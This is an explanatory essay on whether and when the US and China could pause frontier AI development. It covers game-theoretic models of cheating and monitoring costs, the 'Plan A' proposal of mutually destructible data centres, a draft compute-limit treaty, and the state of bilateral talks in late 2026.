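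The post's argument about debt is stronger. Lenders who had lost money in one pause would ask for higher interest afterwards, knowing that governments might order another. Specialised builders would have gone bankrupt, and engineers would have found other work. But the buildings and grid connections would still exist, and new owners could buy them cheaply from the bankrupt builders. Internet companies recovered in this way after the dotcom crash of 2000, though it took years. According to the post, computing would also keep getting cheaper, so restarting would cost less each year. A badly handled pause could last much longer than anyone intended, but that would not make it permanent.

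## How long a pause agreed between rivals stays possible

If the two leading AI countries paused together, neither would fall behind the other, so a joint pause should be easier to accept than a pause by one country alone. Each would still have to trust that the other had stopped. If both kept building data centres during the pause, a government that decided to cheat in the third year would have far more computing power than one that cheated in the first. In one recent model, an agreement of this kind holds for about a year and a half.

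### Pausing early or late

People who favour a late pause argue that researchers need models worth studying, which is why Amodei saw little use in a pause in 2023. They can also point out that governments rarely accept large sacrifices before a crisis. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wanted a halt, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) to agree to one.

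The main argument for preparing now is that a pause needs systems that take years to build. Inspectors have to know where the chips are and how they are being used. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists much of what is missing, including agreed limits on computing power, rules about which data centres to watch, and switches that can disable chips. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research and policy work done now can make later agreements cheaper to verify and reduce the security concerns they raise.

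Waiting can also make a pause harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread, and governments to build secret data centres once they see what AI could do for them. If someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, inspectors will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which is much more intrusive. Nobody can reliably predict when someone will train such a model, so Scher and colleagues would rather stop too soon than too late.

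Governments could build the inspection system now and decide later when to pause, so people on both sides of this argument can support the preparation. They would still disagree about when to pause, which depends on how long a pause can last and how much each month of it is worth.

### Why cheating gets faster during a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied the first of these questions in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026). Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI but continue safety research. They also keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months.

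The follower can make progress in two ways. It can do its own research, and it can learn from what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. If *F* is the leader's capability and *B* the follower's, then the follower's speed at time *t* is

d*B*/d*t* = *a* e^(*γt*) × *φ*(*B*)/*φ*(0) + *δ* × max(*F* − *B*, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a*, grows at rate *γ* as computing power accumulates, and speeds up further as the follower's models get better at helping, an effect measured by *φ*. The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower copies enough from the leader to close a fixed fraction *δ* of the remaining gap, about 10.6 percent in Gan's example.

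Copying therefore helps a lot at first and very little at the end. Suppose the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower closes 10 percent of the remaining gap by copying and another 2.5 units by its own research. It closes 12.5 units in the first month, and at that rate it would catch up in 8 months. But copying contributes less as the gap narrows, so catching up takes about 16 months.

If the follower waits a year before cheating, it can close the gap faster. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so a year of growth doubles the follower's own research to 5 units a month. The gap between the two countries' best models is still 100, so an observer who compared only those models would notice no change. But closing the gap now takes about 11 months, or about 7 if the follower waits two years.

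In Gan's full model, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. After one year of compliance it needs 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. This catch-up time sets the leader's response window, the time it has to discover a secret breach and restart its own programme. A promise to detect cheating within ten months would therefore be adequate at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

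### What each side would pay for monitoring

Detecting a breach sooner takes more monitoring, and both countries have to think the agreement is worth what they give up for it. Gan assigns a country a value of 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for an open race, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 0.6 for continuing to wait while its rival advances. If inspectors expose the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race.

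Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of exposure, *p*, is high enough that

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

which means a *p* of at least 0.32. Inspectors who have 12 months to reach that probability can work at a modest pace. With half the time, they have to find breaches twice as fast, and Gan assumes that this costs twice as much. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

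| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. At month 24 the countries could still deter each other, but both would rather race than keep the agreement.

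A 32 percent chance of exposure is very low for a matter of national survival, since cheating would succeed about two times in three. By Gan's figures, the most monitoring that either country would pay for at the start would give only a 49 percent chance of exposing a breach within a year. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of catching a cheat would therefore refuse the agreement from the beginning, unless monitoring were much cheaper than Gan assumes.

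### Which assumptions set the date

The month 18.9 figure depends on many guesses. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. Gan chose the national values and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Changing these inputs one at a time shows which ones affect the result.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
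|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| AI would take 36 months, not 18, to reach the final level at full speed | 19.1 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never starts |
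| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race, not half | 2.9 |
| The follower's time to answer a cheating leader shrinks too | 12.4 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, so cheating is less tempting and both countries are willing to give up more to keep the agreement. The figure for cheaper monitoring is partly an artefact of the example's 36-month pause. After month 31.8, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

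How long a pause stays possible depends heavily on the resources needed for monitoring and hardly at all on how fast AI would have advanced without the pause. This supports Harack's case for working on verification now. However, Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Inspections also reveal secrets, and a government that feared this might find them unacceptable however few resources they took.

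The response window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding chips, a cheater in the third year would need as long to catch up as one in the first. Gan treats the growth as given, although a pause might slow it by making new data centres less profitable.

Another assumption is that overtaking the paused leader wins the contest. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader. But if the leader notices nothing and restarts after 36 months, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. The cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation. Otherwise, the follower is much less dangerous than the model implies.

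Governments' beliefs about the danger of AI also change the result. Gan assumes that a secret advance carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If leaders put the risk at 34 percent and the other inputs stayed the same, successful cheating would be worth no more to them than cooperating, even without inspectors. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an interview with the research group FAR.AI, one of the treaty's authors similarly argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence, one with aims its makers did not intend, would kill its owner too.

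The threat to restart the race is meant to deter cheating, but a government that thinks racing is almost suicidal will not carry it out. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's own risk estimates, an open race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, so the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and a cheater can count on this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

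### What a month of delay is worth

In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026), Gan estimates how much a pause would reduce danger depending on when it begins. The timeline starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI. At full speed, AI would surpass the best human experts 18 months later, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. This figure also comes from the AI Futures Project.

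Gan adds up the danger as cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75 percent corresponds to 1.386. A month's pause adds safety knowledge, which reduces all the danger still to come, but it also means another month of living with the current model. The value of the month is

*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge it adds, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of standing still. At the start this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117. One month's pause at that point would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72.

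The value of a pause falls as AI advances, and by month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. By then the current model is dangerous to have around, and little of the danger is still to come, so new knowledge can do little to reduce it. This is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for clear evidence, because three-quarters of the danger in this scenario comes in the last three months. A pause that moved researchers' chips into safety work would be worth more, 0.255 at the start, but it would also become harmful by month 16.7.

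The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a later pause can be worth more because better models can make safety research more productive, so a month spent studying them may teach more than a month spent on weak ones. Gan acknowledges this argument and tested it with a 12-month pause. Pausing at the beginning was still best even if safety research became three times as productive over the period. Waiting was better only if half of what researchers learned early also became useless for later models. The best starting date then moved to month 9.2, and a pause at that point reduced the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

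These results support pausing early within the 18 months, but they don't cover a pause before AI can automate its own engineering. They also depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan inferred this productivity from the AI Futures Project's judgement that careful regulation would reduce the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. If research were half as productive and the danger ahead were the same, a month's pause at the start would be worth about half as much.

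In Gan's model of rival countries, the benefit of a longer joint pause depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can, a 12-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause reduces it to 7 percent. If the follower instead carries on to the same level with its own weaker safety research, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

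### Plan A and its destructible data centres

The AI Futures Project published its own proposal, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a fictional history of the years to 2040, which the group offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the aim as slowing superintelligence enough for the world to be ready for it.

In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power consumption of large data centres, and both countries move their chips to sites that the other can audit. Chip factories sell only to licensed customers. The two governments let AI improve slowly until the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts. They then pause development, use millions of these AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and resume around 2040. Scott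 Alexander, a blogger who worked on the project, reports an estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. He thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

Plan A does not propose a much longer halt because, Alexander explains, arms control agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might also build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade, and better chips and methods would eventually let people do it with equipment too small to find. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone answering for the plan's authors put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly decay before 2040 at about 50 percent, and the chance that a secret project would build AI more capable than top experts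 by then without being noticed at about 10 percent.

Plan A would let computing power grow throughout the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the result could be worse than if there had never been one. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, AI would therefore improve itself 25 times faster than without the deal. In 2040 it would do so about 600 times faster, and a process that might have taken a year could be over within a day.

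The proposal is therefore to make the extra computing power easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the buildings. Both countries would then be roughly back where they started.

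Forethought's strongest objection is that a country might not carry out its threat to destroy a rival's data centres if the rival broke the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks, but here that fear could discourage a country from enforcing the deal. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed its data centres, the Americans would destroy China's in return. China would lose an enormous part of its economy and might still be behind, since the United States could already have copied its new model elsewhere. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the Americans could quickly rebuild. A president who had not negotiated the deal, or who doubted the danger, might prefer to race.

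Rivals would also have to detect cheating and destroy the chips very quickly, because a delay of even a few days could be fatal. Even then, a cheater could have disabled the switches in advance. Forethought suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, highly reliable AI systems could destroy the chips without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies before anyone had checked it.

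The switches could invite attack. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warned that the devices in an earlier proposal would be a tempting target for hackers. Under Plan A, a rival government would hold the controls legitimately. In a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, each country would know that the other could shut down the AI systems in its hospitals and factories, and might want to act first. Splitting the controls among several countries would reduce this danger but make it harder to respond to cheating in time.

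The terms that would make the deal acceptable also make it harder to keep. Several commentators in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubted that China would sign anything that left it permanently behind. Plan A addresses this by publishing research and letting China nearly match American computing power. But when rivals are nearly equal, each has less time to respond if the other cheats. In Gan's model, if the countries are equal and a secret six-month lead is decisive, no agreement can start. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4. These figures are for a pause that begins when AI can automate its own engineering, so they do not apply directly to Plan A, whose pause begins later. They do suggest that Plan A's planned five-year pause would need far cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a threat of destruction that both sides believed.

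In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that an American president could not simply order the terms of such a deal into effect. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts would hear the owners' claims. A serious enough crisis might overcome much of that resistance at first, but the deal would still have to survive several elections after the fear had faded.

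Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because this keeps more options open. Governments that start with few chips can add more if that proves safer, but governments that start with many will be very reluctant to destroy them. This approach would also slow or stop Gan's clock. Its main drawbacks are that new software can leak to secret projects far more easily than chips can, and that a large model whose reasoning people can read may be safer than a smaller, more efficient one whose reasoning they can't. Forethought is unsure which approach is better.

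### A treaty that stops before the danger point

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping much earlier to avoid relying on destruction after a breach. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Several existing models, including DeepSeek's R1, had already been trained with more operations than the upper limit allows. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale.

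Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition and track new chips from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and members could in the end disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems. Because the treaty would stop AI before it becomes dangerous to run, inspectors could concentrate on training and leave most use alone.

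The treaty also bans some research, though Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would be 1/243 of the original amount after five years, and an illegal project could fit into a much smaller building. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a few of those people could work on a better method without using many chips, and they would be much harder to find than a data centre.

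Existing chips are another weakness, because a country that left the treaty could use them immediately. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness so that people can keep using AI. They note that if governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested the same approach for Plan A, estimating that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years and arguing that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. A member of the project replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a greater threat if nobody else had any.

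The treaty was also designed for the AI of 2025. It was expected to be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but it came with a warning that further advances could weaken it. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Controls on training may no longer be enough, at least for hacking.

### Where American and Chinese talks stand

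As of early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments have announced no limit on AI training and no inspections that could verify one. But after a summit in September, the United States announced both an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". America's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that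 agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

A channel for incidents could help in any later pause, because a government that detects something suspicious needs a quick way to ask about it. But the channel does not let either country check the answer. If Alexander's estimate of one or two years for the monitoring technology is right, a verified pause could hardly begin before the end of 2027, even if both governments decided on one immediately.
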